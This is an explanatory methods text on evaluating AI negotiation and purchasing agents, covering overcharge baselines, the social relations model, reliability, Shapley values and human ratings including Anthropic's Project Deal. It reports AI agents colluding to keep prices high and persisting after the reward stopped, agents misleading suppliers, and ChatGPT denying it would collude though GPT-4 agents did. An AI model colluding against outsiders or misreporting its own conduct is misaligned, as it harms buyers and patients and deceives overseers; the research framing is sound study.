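A hospital that pays $70 for syringes has no way to see that the price would have been $60. It may think that syringes are expensive and never complain. Few victims of an overcharge or a distant shortage know that anyone has harmed them, so complaints are an even poorer measure here than between the parties to a deal. The evaluator has to estimate the harm:

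harm = third party's position without the agents' conduct − its position with it

The first term never happened, so someone has to choose a substitute for it. The choice can change the answer a great deal, as in this invented case where the hospital pays $70:

| Comparison | Price | Estimated overcharge per case |
|---|---|---|
| Same suppliers last year, when people set the prices | $68 | $2 |
| Similar region where people still set the prices | $64 | $6 |
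| Competitive price calculated from costs and demand | $60 | $10 |

Last year's price is easy to find, but using it understates the harm if the suppliers were already colluding or if costs have fallen since. Comparing prices with a similar region accounts for cost changes that affect both places, provided the regions really are similar. Calculating the competitive price requires a model of demand and honest cost figures from the suppliers. Using cost as the competitive price is a mistake when products differ. In the market studied by Fish and colleagues, this would count an ordinary markup of 0.47 as collusion.

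"Without the agents" may also mean that firms use other software. Bichler and colleagues tested seven older learning algorithms in pairs in their winner-takes-all market. After 10 million periods, 20 of the 21 pairings that did not include an algorithm called UCB had reached the competitive region. Two copies of UCB kept prices near the ceiling. The algorithms that learned only from their own profits typically took about 600,000 periods to become competitive, so a firm that replaced one of them with a language model might not have been charging competitive prices before the switch.

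Each comparison suits a different question. A regulator who wants to know whether agents have made a market worse should compare it with the market before agents were used. A hospital deciding whether to approve a supplier's agent is more interested in the competitive price, since it doesn't help the hospital to know that the agent overcharges no more than people did.

The choice of baseline price often matters less for a validity coefficient. If every agent operates in the same market, the evaluator subtracts the same figure from each agent's price, so the correlation with the cooperation score doesn't change. The choice matters more when agents work in different markets. If vendors sell the high-scoring agents mainly in regions where prices were already inflated, a comparison with last year's prices will make those agents look harmless. Using the competitive price as the baseline would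 remove this particular distortion.

Switching off a suspect agent and watching the price can mislead an evaluator. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) found that agents that had colluded for a reward continued after the reward stopped, even when the researchers told them it had stopped. When the researchers replaced one colluding agent, the remaining one kept colluding. An evaluator who replaced one supplier's agent and saw no price change might conclude that the agent had done nothing wrong. Wiping the agents' memory ended the collusion, but agents that kept part of their memory often continued to collude. A fair comparison therefore requires resetting all the agents.

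### How far out to count

The hospital may pass on part of its $30 loss. If it charges insurers $12 more, it loses $18 and they lose $12, so an evaluator who adds the insurers' $12 to the original $30 counts that $12 twice. But if the hospital cancels treatments because it has no spare syringes, patients may suffer a further loss, which the evaluator should add.

The boundary can also determine whether agents behaved well. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), six players each received 40 units and had ten rounds to pay into a common fund. If the fund falls short of 120, a disaster may destroy everything they kept. When the chance of disaster is 10 percent, players keep an average of 36 units each if nobody pays and 20 each if they split the target equally. Paying is therefore worse for the group at that risk, yet four of the five models tested contributed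 about an equal share at every positive level of risk.

Suppose people outside the group would also lose *L* units in total if the disaster happened. Contributing leaves the group worse off by 6 × 16 = 96 and saves the outsiders 0.1 × *L* on average, so it is worthwhile overall if *L* is more than 960. The same contributions would therefore seem wasteful to an evaluator who counts only the six players and praiseworthy to one who also counts a large town. That praise might be misplaced, though, because four of the five models also contributed when the risk was zero and there was nobody to protect.

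No formula gives the right boundary, but a workable rule is to name in advance the groups that count, starting with those that lose most directly, and to stop when adding another group could no longer change which agent looks better. For the hospital's suppliers, that might mean including the hospital and its patients but leaving out the insurers' shareholders. The evaluator should also count gains. If two suppliers halve the traffic outside a school by sharing lorries, the evaluator should record that just as it would record a price increase.

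### Whether this is still cooperation

A designer of cooperation tests could object that harm to outsiders belongs to a different quality, such as honesty or respect for the law. Cartel members do cooperate, and *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) uses the term "cooperative behavior" for agents dividing up a market between them. On this view, a score that predicts which agents will collude is working well, and marking it down for the hospital's loss would confuse cooperation with how agents treat outsiders.

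Collusion can reasonably be called cooperation, but a score that counts it can mislead people who use the score to approve agents. A hospital manager who sees a high cooperation score on a supplier's agent will probably be reassured, and won't suspect that the agent may be unusually good at working with competitors to keep prices high. Asking the agent is not a reliable check either. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it replied that it would not, although GPT-4 agents had set prices well above the competitive level in their experiment.

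The narrow meaning is therefore fine for research on how agents treat one another, but the criteria for approval have to include third-party harm. That harm has to be recorded separately from joint surplus, because adding the two would let a large gain for the suppliers hide the hospital's loss.

The test may also need to change. An ordinary two-player prisoner's dilemma has no outsiders, so an agent that would refuse to cooperate when doing so harms an outsider gets the same score as one that would cooperate anyway. Adding a third player who loses points whenever the other two cooperate would distinguish the two agents. If the developer keeps the two-player version, the documentation should include a warning to buyers that a high score may be associated with higher prices for the agent's customers.

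## Separating an agent's contribution from its counterpart's

Every outcome measured so far takes at least two agents to produce. The gain from early delivery requires one agent to ask a question and the other to give a useful answer. In tests by Keppo and colleagues, patient agents overcharged much less when their rival was impatient.

When an outcome depends on both agents in a deal, one agent's record partly reflects its counterparts. This contaminates comparisons between agents, just as differences between rich and poor territories contaminate comparisons between salesmen. The effect averages out over many deals if agents are paired at random. But agents with high cooperation scores may attract counterparts that are easier to deal with, and then the validity coefficient will be wrong no matter how many deals the evaluator counts.

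### The social relations model

Psychologists who study pairs of people have the same difficulty. In 1984, David Kenny and Lawrence La Voie described a way of handling it, the social relations model. Back and Kenny (2010), in *The Social Relations Model*, illustrate it with people in a bar. Alan may smile at Debby because he smiles at everyone, because everyone smiles at Debby, or because he likes her in particular. For two agents, the model is:

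outcome = overall mean + agent effect + counterpart effect + pairing effect + error

The overall mean is the average outcome across all agents and counterparts. The agent effect is how much an agent raises or lowers outcomes on average across counterparts, and the counterpart effect is how much a counterpart raises or lowers them on average across agents. The pairing effect is how much a particular agent and counterpart shift outcomes beyond their separate effects, for example because they share a convention for writing offers. Error is the chance variation between repeated meetings of the same pair.

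To separate the agent effect from the counterpart effect, the evaluator needs each agent to meet several counterparts and each counterpart to meet several agents. A round-robin does this by having every agent meet every other agent. A block design does it by having everyone in one group meet everyone in another, which suits a hospital comparing buyers' agents that deal only with sellers' agents. Back and Kenny add that each pair has to meet at least twice if the evaluator wants to separate the pairing effect from error.

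*Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* (2026) describes a related analysis of language models, which tests whether some agents consistently influence their neighbours' opinions more than others do. The analysis divides the variation in influence among the agent, the network and the statement under discussion. If the agent's share is close to zero, the agents are largely interchangeable as influencers, and ranking them would be pointless. The same check is worth making before ranking agents on a cooperation outcome.

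### A worked example

Suppose the hospital tries three purchasing agents, A, B and C, with the agents of three suppliers. Each purchasing agent places one similar order with each supplier, and the hospital records its gain in dollars:

| | Supplier 1 | Supplier 2 | Supplier 3 | Average | Agent effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 80 | 60 | 40 | 60 | +10 |
| Agent B | 70 | 50 | 30 | 50 | 0 |
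| Agent C | 60 | 40 | 20 | 40 | −10 |
| Average | 70 | 50 | 30 | 50 | |
| Counterpart effect | +20 | 0 | −20 | | |

An agent effect is the agent's average minus the overall mean of 50, and a counterpart effect is the supplier's average minus 50. The overall mean plus the two effects equals each entry, so there is no residual to attribute to pairing or error. For example, A's gain from supplier 3 is 50 + 10 − 20 = 40.

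If A had met only supplier 3 and C had met only supplier 1, the hospital would have recorded gains of $40 for A and $60 for C. C would look $20 better, although A does $20 better than C with every supplier. More orders with the same pairings would not correct the error.

Suppose A had gained $85 and $55 from suppliers 1 and 2, and B had gained $65 and $55. All the averages stay the same, but A's gain from supplier 1 is $5 more than the two effects predict. A may have some advantage with this supplier, or it may have been lucky. The hospital would have to run the same order again, preferably several times, to find out.

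A counterpart effect doesn't necessarily describe the counterpart's character. Supplier 1 may be generous, or it may simply have lower costs.

A high agent effect also doesn't mean that an agent is cooperative. If the orders concern only price, every dollar that A gains over B comes from a supplier, so the suppliers end up $10 worse off with A than with B. To see this, the hospital should also record the supplier's gain and work out how each purchasing agent shifts it, which the model calls the agent's counterpart effect. An agent that finds savings for both sides raises both its principal's gain and the supplier's, while one that misleads suppliers raises its principal's gain and lowers the supplier's. Joint surplus would hide this difference because it adds the two gains together.

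### How many counterparts an agent needs

In practice, pairing effects and chance blur the agent effect, so the hospital needs to know how many counterparts make it reliable. If all agents meet the same counterparts, and *k* is the number of counterparts and *r* the number of orders with each:

reliability = agent variance ÷ (agent variance + pairing variance ÷ *k* + error variance ÷ (*k* × *r*))

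Every agent meets the same counterparts, so the counterparts' effects cancel out of the comparison and counterpart variance does not appear. If each agent instead meets its own random selection of counterparts, the counterpart variance is added to the pairing variance and is also divided by *k*.

Suppose that agents account for 10 percent of the variance in outcomes, counterparts for 20 percent, pairings for 20 percent and chance for 50 percent. These are invented shares, but they show how the design matters:

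| Counterparts per agent | Orders with each | Reliability, same counterparts for all | Reliability, different random counterparts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| 7 | 4 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| 28 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.92 |

The second and third rows both use 28 orders per agent, but meeting 28 counterparts once each is more informative than meeting seven of them four times each. With seven shared counterparts, reliability cannot exceed 0.78 no matter how many orders each agent handles, because extra orders reduce chance variation but not the pairing effects. A hospital that will deal only with those seven suppliers can ignore this limit, since it wants to know how an agent performs with those seven.

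By the attenuation formula, a perfectly reliable cooperation score whose true correlation with the outcome is 0.50 would have an observed correlation of 0.32 in the first row and 0.45 in the third. *Estimating the reliability of round-robin judgments with social relations confirmatory factor analyses* (Nestler, Lüdtke and Robitzsch, 2026) gives general formulas for groups in which everyone rates everyone else.

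Vaccaro and colleagues used about 200 negotiations per agent in the AI negotiation competition because they wanted a sample large enough for the same agent to win at least 95 percent of simulated competitions. That standard is reasonable for awarding a prize, but a validity coefficient depends on the whole ranking, and the order of the agents in the middle can still be mostly luck even when there is a clear winner.

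### What is known about people

Decades of research on whether personality predicts negotiation outcomes produced weak and inconsistent results, although most people who have haggled would say that some negotiators are better than others. One explanation is that researchers tried to predict an outcome that depends on two people from the traits of one.

Elfenbein, Eisenkraft and colleagues (2018), in *On the relative importance of individual-level characteristics and dyadic interaction effects*, tried to measure how much negotiation results depend on the particular pair. They recruited twins, because if the same two people negotiated twice, memories of the first negotiation would affect the second. One group negotiated one-on-one with a series of counterparts, while their twins negotiated elsewhere with the counterparts' twins. If Ann does unusually well against Bob, and her twin does unusually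 well against Bob's twin, the advantage probably comes from the pairing.

The negotiations were about dividing a fixed amount. Pairing effects explained more of the variation in the economic results than individual differences did. But individual differences explained more than twice as much of the variation in how the negotiators felt about the negotiation as pairing effects did. Twins are imperfect substitutes for each other, so the exact shares are less certain than the contrast between the economic results and the negotiators' feelings.

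Negotiators' behaviour is more consistent from one partner to the next than their earnings are. Elfenbein, Curhan and Eisenkraft (2023), in *Negotiator Consistency, Counterpart Consistency, and Reciprocity in Behavior Across Partners*, had people in groups of four negotiate with each of the other three in turn, and coded a wide range of their behaviour. They found extensive agent effects and moderate counterpart effects, and negotiators also tended to behave like the person opposite them. So people have a recognizable way of negotiating, but how much money they make depends heavily on whom they face.

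If the same is true of AI agents, a cooperation score should predict an agent's conduct better than it predicts the agent's profits, but whether it is true remains an open question. In the competition, completion rates varied between agents by far more than the two or three percentage points that chance alone would typically produce, so the agents did affect whether a deal happened. But those agents had widely differing instructions, with some instructed to be ruthless, and the agents a hospital would seriously consider may be more alike.

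Researchers can separate an agent's contribution from its counterpart's more easily when the agents are AIs than when they are people. They can wipe an AI agent's memory and run the same negotiation again, so they don't need twins.

### Tournaments and fixed panels

A round-robin tournament gives the cleanest estimates, but the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of agents, from 45 pairs for 10 agents to 19,306 for 197. Vaccaro and colleagues could afford this partly because every agent ran on GPT-4o mini, a small, cheap model. Only the agents' instructions differed, so the measured effects are effects of instructions, and an evaluator can't assume they would be the same size in a more capable model.

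Each agent also needs to play every role. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) reports that nearly all the models it tests captured more of the surplus as sellers than as buyers. Models may have learned that sellers ask for a lot, or the test's price limits may have given sellers more room. Either way, an agent scored only as a seller would look better than the same agent scored only as a buyer.

An agent's results can also depend on the goods it trades. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), which averages each model's results over five opponents, OpenAI's o3 kept 44 to 50 percent of the surplus as a buyer whatever its reservation value. DeepSeek-V3's share as a seller fell from 55 percent for the cheapest items to 45 percent for the most expensive. Two middle-ranked models, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, swapped ranks at the higher prices. If an evaluator gave one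 of them more of the expensive items, the difference between their scores would partly reflect the items.

Even a balanced tournament measures agents only against the other entrants. A strong reciprocator such as Claude Opus 4.6 would rank above Llama 3.3 70B among cooperators and below it among defectors, so the evaluator has to choose entrants that resemble the agents' future counterparts.

A fixed panel needs fewer pairings than matching every agent with every other. If every agent meets the same 28 counterparts, for example, 100 agents need 2,800 pairings instead of 4,950. The evaluator can add new agents later without rerunning the old ones, as long as the panel stays the same. That is hard to ensure if the panel consists of commercial models, which vendors update and withdraw. Developers may also learn which counterparts are on the panel and tune their agents to them, and the results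 would then be a poor guide to how those agents do with other counterparts.

Scripted counterparts avoid the problem of updates, but they may react differently from real ones. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) measures how sensitive a model's cooperation rate is to replacing a plain persona in its instructions with a more descriptive one. For GPT-5.2, the sensitivity was 0.271 against fixed opponents and 0.752 when both players were language models. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were also more sensitive with live opponents, while DeepSeek-V3.2 was slightly less so. When two agents respond to each other, small differences between them can grow over the rounds, and a scripted panel will miss some of this effect. A panel with both scripted and live counterparts would show whether the ranking depends on it.

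### Random assignment and saved markets

A marketplace operator can't usually make every agent meet the same counterparts, but it may be able to assign counterparts at random. Counterpart effects then even out on average, but slowly. In the worked example, the three suppliers' effects have a standard deviation of about 16. If A and B each met three randomly chosen suppliers, random assignment alone would give the difference between their averages a standard error of about 13, more than the true gap of 10. With 30 suppliers each, the standard error would be about 4.

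The operator must also randomize who deals with whom. Anthropic assigned models to principals at random in Project Deal, a small market in which its models traded on behalf of employees. This prevents one model from getting the better goods or the more reasonable principals, but the models' counterparts can still differ if the agents choose whom to deal with.

Random assignment also fails when agents affect one another. If agent A buys the last cheap syringes, B has to pay more, and that extra cost inflates A's measured advantage. If every hospital switched to A, the advantage would shrink or vanish.

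BazaarBench replaced 20 of the 100 agents in a saved market. This partly separates an agent's contribution from its counterpart's, because differences between copies of the market can come only from the new agents or from chance. But it measures the combined effect of all 20 replacements, including their dealings with one another. Measuring one agent's effect requires replacing only that agent and running many more copies of the market, because one agent's results are so noisy.

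Treating the 20 agents as 20 independent observations would be wrong. In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (Zheng, Luo and Luu, 2026), copies of the model Qwen3-122B received private briefs about how to divide a budget. Some groups of eight then talked in pairs for 30 rounds, other copies wrote privately for the same number of steps, and others did neither. All the copies answered a ten-question personality questionnaire, unrelated to the budget, before and after. Compared with the copies that did neither, the answers of those that talked shifted by about 0.9 points more in total across five personality traits, or about 0.18 points per trait. The answers of those that wrote privately shifted by about 0.7 points more in total. The difference between talking and writing alone could be chance, so much of the shift may come from accumulating text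 rather than from interaction.

That uncertainty about the cause doesn't rescue the assumption of independence. Agents in one market share a history and affect one another's results, and Zheng and colleagues therefore count each interacting group as one observation. When some of the variation is common to the whole market, a standard formula gives the number of independent agents that would be equally informative about the average:

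effective number = number of agents ÷ (1 + (agents per market − 1) × share of variance common to the market)

With five markets of 20 tested agents each and a common share of 0.2, the effective sample size is 100 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.2), or about 21. The evaluator needs more markets to increase it. Running one market with 1,000 agents would not help much, since it would still have only one history.

### Deployment logs and chosen partners

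A company with records of real deals can run one regression to estimate the effects of each agent, each counterpart, order size, date and type of goods. This works even if no two agents met the same set of counterparts, as long as shared counterparts link all the agents, directly or through other agents.

In the worked example, suppose that A dealt only with supplier 3 and gained $40, while C dealt only with supplier 1 and gained $60. We can't tell from these two records whether the difference comes from the agents or the suppliers. But suppose B dealt with both, gaining $70 from supplier 1 and $30 from supplier 3. A did $10 better than B with supplier 3, and C did $10 worse than B with supplier 1. So A is better than C by $20, which is correct, even though A and C never met the same supplier.

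The comparison between A and C now depends on B's two orders. If B was lucky on one of them, that luck will distort the comparison, so the evaluator should check how many deals link each pair of agents. The regression can also adjust only for what the company recorded, so if C usually handles urgent orders and nobody logged urgency, it will attribute the cost of urgency to C.

Partner choice is a more serious problem. *Individual differences in negotiation* (Elfenbein, 2021) lists how negotiators select each other as one of five mechanisms by which individual differences affect negotiation. The regression assumes that pairing effects are unrelated to who meets whom. Agents that can choose their counterparts will often violate this assumption by returning to those with which they do unusually well.

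Suppose C is somewhat compatible with supplier 2 and gains 60 there instead of 40, but still gains only 60 and 20 from the others. C's average over the three suppliers is 47, which is below B's 50. If C deals only with supplier 2, where B gained 50, the regression puts C ahead of B by $10. If a hospital then chose C and sent it to all three suppliers, C would gain about $3 less per supplier than B.

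An agent's conduct can also distort the log by affecting which counterparts choose to deal with it. If experienced suppliers stop dealing with an agent that misleads them, only inexperienced ones will remain. The agent will then look like a skilled negotiator, and it may have few disputes because its remaining counterparts notice less. A cooperative agent may attract other cooperative agents, which makes its deals go more smoothly than its own conduct would explain.

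Whether to remove the effect of partner choice from an agent's record depends on the purpose of the score. If the hospital will let its agent find suppliers freely, the ability to find and keep good ones is part of what it is buying, and the raw record may be closer to the results it will get. If the hospital assigns suppliers to its agent, or if a regulator wants to know how an agent treats whoever it meets, the effect of partner choice should be removed.

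A marketplace operator can estimate the difference by assigning a small share of requests at random, perhaps 5 percent, and comparing those deals with the rest. It should also log the approaches that agents refused or ignored. Without that log, the operator can't distinguish an agent that refuses to deal with weak counterparts from one that weak counterparts never approach.

### Shapley values for teams

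The social relations model is harder to apply when three or more agents work on one task, because the outcome belongs to the whole team. A common alternative is the rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a group's gain among its members. Each member's share is the average amount it adds on joining the group, taken over every order in which the members could join one at a time.

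Suppose a hospital's purchasing team has a finder that looks for suppliers, a negotiator and a checker that reads the contracts. The negotiator alone gains $30 per order, the negotiator and finder together gain $60, the negotiator and checker together gain $42, and all three gain $90. Without the negotiator, the others gain nothing.

| Order of joining | Finder adds | Negotiator adds | Checker adds |
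|---|---|---|---|
| Finder, negotiator, checker | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| Finder, checker, negotiator | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| Negotiator, finder, checker | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Negotiator, checker, finder | 48 | 30 | 12 |
| Checker, finder, negotiator | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| Checker, negotiator, finder | 48 | 42 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 21 | 57 | 12 |

The values add up to the team's $90, and an agent that never adds anything gets zero. However, the evaluator needs a result for every possible subteam. Three agents make seven subteams, ten make 1,023, and 20 make more than a million, and each subteam may need several runs. Sampling some of the orders at random reduces the work. Deployment logs don't help much, since they usually contain only the full team's results.

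The rule is of little use for a deal between two parties. Neither can make a deal alone, so the rule gives each half of the joint surplus, whether or not it contributed the idea that created it. A better comparison replaces an agent with an ordinary substitute instead of removing it. If the deal is worth $60 with the hospital's agent and $40 with a substitute that never asks about delivery, the hospital's agent has added $20. The answer depends on the substitute, so the evaluator should name it in advance.

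A Shapley value also measures only contribution to the result. A negotiator that gets its $57 by deceiving suppliers has the same value as one that gets it honestly. An agent that willingly shares everything it knows may get a low value because a teammate already knew it.

### Teams made of copies

In many experiments, copies of one AI model interact with each other. Under the social relations model, each copy's outcome is the sum of the overall mean, the AI model's agent effect, its counterpart effect, a pairing effect and error, and the evaluator observes only that sum.

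Suppose the average outcome is $50. Model X gains $10 more than average whoever it meets and leaves its counterparts $10 worse off. Model Y affects neither its own outcome nor its counterpart's. Two copies of X get 50 + 10 − 10 = $50 each, as do two copies of Y. When X meets Y, X gets $60 and Y gets $40. Running each model only with copies of itself would never reveal that X takes advantage of others. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* has the same limitation, because each of its science teams consisted of copies of one model.

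Copies may also work together unusually well because they share habits. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) tests this with Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and must give each other hints. Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 points in teams of its own copies, and o4-mini averaged 11.3. Teams with one Grok 3 Mini and one to four o4-minis scored in between. By contrast, older game-playing agents trained by reinforcement learning do much worse with unfamiliar partners than with copies of themselves. If this preliminary result from one pair of models holds up, scores from teams of copies may be a fair guide to a model's ability to coordinate with others. They still would not separate its agent effect from its counterpart effect in a game where players' interests conflict.

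It is even harder to judge individual agents from a group's total. A group of ten agents has a cooperation rate of 30 percent if each cooperates 30 percent of the time, but also if three always cooperate and seven never do. A hospital that hired one agent from the second group would get either a very cooperative agent or a very uncooperative one.

*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) reports a mismatch of this kind between language models and people. The researchers used language models to repeat a large experiment in which people played a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours in a network. In one version, each of 625 players had about four neighbours. The researchers tried nine models and kept Llama 4, whose average cooperation came closest to the human average.

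Cooperation among the Llama agents fell in the early rounds and then levelled off, as it had among people. The similar level is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers chose the model for its closeness to the human average. The match was also only approximate. In the 625-player network, people cooperated 36.8 percent of the time and the agents 29.1 percent. Cooperation rates varied much more among individual people than among individual agents, with standard deviations of 17 and 7 percentage points.

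The agents also followed different decision rules from humans. The researchers estimated how likely a player was to cooperate, given the player's last move and how many neighbours had just cooperated. In the same network, the agents' probabilities for players who had just cooperated were typically about 40 percentage points off the human ones. For players who had just defected, the agents' probability of cooperating changed with the number of cooperating neighbours in the opposite direction from the human one. Replacing 20 percent of the agents with players that moved at random reduced the error after cooperation to about 25 points.

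An evaluator who compared only the two curves of total cooperation would have expected the agents to respond to a neighbour's defection roughly as people do. Testing that requires a log of each agent's choices and what its neighbours did the round before.

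## Using human ratings of cooperativeness

Human ratings can capture how people felt about dealing with an agent, which a log of its choices does not show. A supplier's sales manager who found a hospital's agent evasive, for example, may offer scarce stock to another customer next time. The easiest way to find out how the manager felt is to ask for a rating of the agent, perhaps from 1 to 7. Ratings cost little to collect and can cover anything the rater noticed. But each rater sees only part of a deal and may like an agent for reasons unrelated to cooperation.

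### Who can rate an agent

| Rater | What the rater sees | What the rater usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| The principal, such as the hospital's purchasing manager | The instructions, the price and the goods that arrived | How the agent treated the supplier, and what the supplier would have accepted |
| A human counterpart, such as the supplier's sales manager | The agent's messages and offers, and whether it kept its word | The agent's instructions, what the hospital would have paid, and any lie that worked |
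| An outside observer, such as an auditor reading transcripts | Both sides' messages, and the reservation values if someone supplies them | What happened after the deal, and how the conversation felt to those in it |

A principal can easily approve of bad conduct. If the agent gets syringes for $62 a case by misleading a supplier, the purchasing manager sees a bargain and gives a high rating. The supplier's sales manager can better judge the agent's conduct, at least if the deception came to light.

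Averaging the two ratings would be a mistake, because a gap between them may reflect a real difference in how the agent treats each side. Research on employees suggests that such gaps are common. *Self-Other Agreement in Job Performance Ratings*, a meta-analysis of 115 samples with 37,752 people, reports a correlation of only 0.22 (0.34 after correction) between workers' ratings of their own performance and their supervisors' ratings.

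When both sides use agents to negotiate, no human takes part in the conversation. The sales manager sees only the finished contract and rates as a principal. Someone has to read the transcript to learn how the hospital's agent behaved.

### What ratings catch that records miss

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), one agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to one he already owned. The records would show a completed deal, possibly at a good price, but only the principal could say whether he had any use for a second snowboard.

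Ratings can also capture how a counterpart experienced the negotiation. In *What do people value when they negotiate?*, Curhan, Elfenbein and Xu (2006) asked 103 students, members of the public and professional negotiators what had been important to them in recent negotiations. Half did not mention the tangible terms. The answers included respect, trust, being listened to and saving face.

Negotiation scholars sorted the answers into four groups, which the researchers used to write 66 questions. After testing them on 141 students, the researchers kept the best 16 and checked on another 272 students that the answers still fell into the same groups. These 16 questions, each with a scale from 1 to 7, form the Subjective Value Inventory. "Subjective value" means the social and emotional consequences of a negotiation.

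To test it, Curhan and colleagues had 104 business students negotiate in random pairs over the sale of recycling equipment. The terms of each deal earned points, so the researchers could compare the students' feelings with their results:

| Feelings about | What the four questions ask | Correlation with points won |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome | Satisfaction with one's own terms and with the balance between the sides, a sense of having lost, whether the terms were legitimate | 0.25 |
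| Oneself | Loss of face, acting on one's principles, competence, appropriate behaviour | −0.06 |
| The process | Whether the counterpart considered one's needs and listened, whether the process was fair and easy | 0.16 |
| The relationship | Impression of the counterpart, trust, satisfaction with the relationship, a foundation for the future | 0.05 |

Only the 0.25 correlation is statistically distinguishable from zero, and at that level points explained about 6 percent of the variation in how students felt about their outcome. Even just after negotiating, they had only a vague idea of how well they had done. An evaluator therefore can't substitute such feelings for measures of joint surplus or of each side's share of it.

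Feelings better predicted whom the students wanted to work with. Weeks later, the students rated their previous counterparts as possible teammates for an exercise that counted towards their grades. Students whose total subjective value was one standard deviation higher rated their counterpart 0.42 standard deviations higher as a teammate, with both sides' points and the counterpart's feelings held constant. The corresponding figure for the student's own points was 0.05. Together, these measures explained only 15 percent of the variation in the ratings.

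*The objective value of subjective value* (Curhan, Elfenbein and Eisenkraft, 2010) describes a two-round experiment in which negotiators who felt better after the first round got better individual and joint economic results in the second, even after the researchers controlled for first-round earnings. For *Getting Off on the Right Foot* (2009), Curhan, Elfenbein and Kilduff surveyed people who had negotiated job offers. Those with higher subjective value were more satisfied with their pay and their jobs a year later and less inclined to leave. The economic terms they had negotiated had no apparent effect on these outcomes.

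The job-offer evidence is weaker because the same people reported both their feelings about the negotiation and their later satisfaction. Someone who tends to be content would score high on both. The two-round result is harder to explain that way, since joint performance doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. But a trait such as patience might both make one negotiation pleasant and improve the next.

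The process and relationship questions are the most useful for rating an AI agent, because nearly all of them are about the counterpart or the dealings with it. The questions about oneself are less relevant, since a supplier can be proud of its own behaviour towards an agent that cheated it. None of the 16 questions covers harm to outsiders, although some people in the original survey said this mattered to them.

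### Project Deal

Project Deal tests whether people notice how well an AI agent has represented them. Anthropic recruited 69 employees in its San Francisco office and gave each $100 to spend. Its model Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Anthropic wrote each agent's instructions from the employee's answers. The agents then listed goods, haggled and closed deals on the company's messaging system without consulting the employees.

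Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. One of the all-Opus markets was real, and its participants exchanged the goods afterwards. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items.

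The participants filled in a survey before they learned which market was real or how the markets differed. They saw the results of all four markets, rated individual deals and ranked the four sets of purchases and sales from best to worst. The table compares participants represented by Opus with those represented by Haiku. The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the model had no effect.

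| Outcome | Opus compared with Haiku | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 more | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 less | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with deals, from 1 to 7 | 0.217 higher | 0.378 |
| Fairness of deals, from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral | 4.05 compared with 4.06 | not reported |
| People who ranked one market above the other | 17 preferred their Opus market, 11 their Haiku market | 0.345 |

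The price differences are large for goods with a median price of $12. In one case, the same seller sold the same broken folding bike to the same buyer for $65 with an Opus agent and $38 with a Haiku agent.

Another of Anthropic's comparisons probably overstates how much the buyer's model affects price. Opus sellers received $24.18 on average from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. When prices are compared for the same item, the estimated effect of the buyer's model is only $2.45, so much of the $5.55 gap probably comes from differences in the goods. Even the smaller estimates may be somewhat off, since the agents chose their partners.

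Anthropic concludes that participants with the weaker model did not notice their disadvantage. The survey is consistent with this but too small to establish it. Only 28 participants had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. Of these, 17 preferred Opus, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 40 to nearly 80 percent. If the true rate were 70 percent, a study of this size would detect the preference only about half the time. The satisfaction ratings are compatible with anything from a slight preference for Haiku to an advantage of about 0.7 points for Opus.

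The near-identical fairness ratings are also less informative than they look, because the scale runs from unfair to one party to unfair to the other. If half the deals got a 2 and the other half a 6, the average would still be 4. If the two ends of the scale represent the seller and the buyer, Haiku's losses as seller and as buyer would cancel out in the average.

The participants may also have been right. If a seller would accept $8 for a lamp and the buyer would pay $18, a person could reasonably consider either $12 or $14.68 a fair price. The experiment shows that a better agent can shift money between the parties without a clear change in ratings, but not that the losing side was treated unfairly.

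Anthropic calls the experiment a pilot with self-selected participants. They were Anthropic employees trading with colleagues, and one told his agent that it was important "to be thought of as nice and not a haggler". Such participants may rate deals more generously than a supplier would. The market was also not especially competitive. Of the 69 participants, 61 started the survey and answered the ranking questions, but only 52 finished it. Those who dropped out may have been less happy with their deals. In the survey, 46 percent said they would pay for such an agent, but Anthropic did not ask them to pay.

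### When people play with AI partners

Project Deal's participants rated deals that they had not negotiated. People who play a game with an AI partner can rate their own experience, and the evaluator can compare their ratings with the team's score. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) did this in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, using the card game in which partners have to give each other hints. Some AI partners followed rules written by people, while others had learned the game by reinforcement learning. Team scores did not differ significantly between the two kinds of partner, but people clearly preferred the rule-based one on nearly all the subjective measures and generally disliked the learned one.

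An evaluator who used only the game score would have called the two partners equally cooperative. Whether the ratings are a better measure than the score depends on the conceptual criterion. A person who can't make sense of a partner's hints has good reason to complain and may stop using that partner. But if the purpose is to win games, marking down the learned partner penalizes it for something that did not affect the result.

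McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022) found a similar gap in *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation*. People played a two-player game with agents trained by reinforcement learning, and each player could gain at the other's expense. People's judgments of an agent's warmth and competence predicted which agents they preferred, even after accounting for how well the game had gone. When people could then choose to play another round with the same agent or alone, these judgments predicted their choice better than the game's results did.

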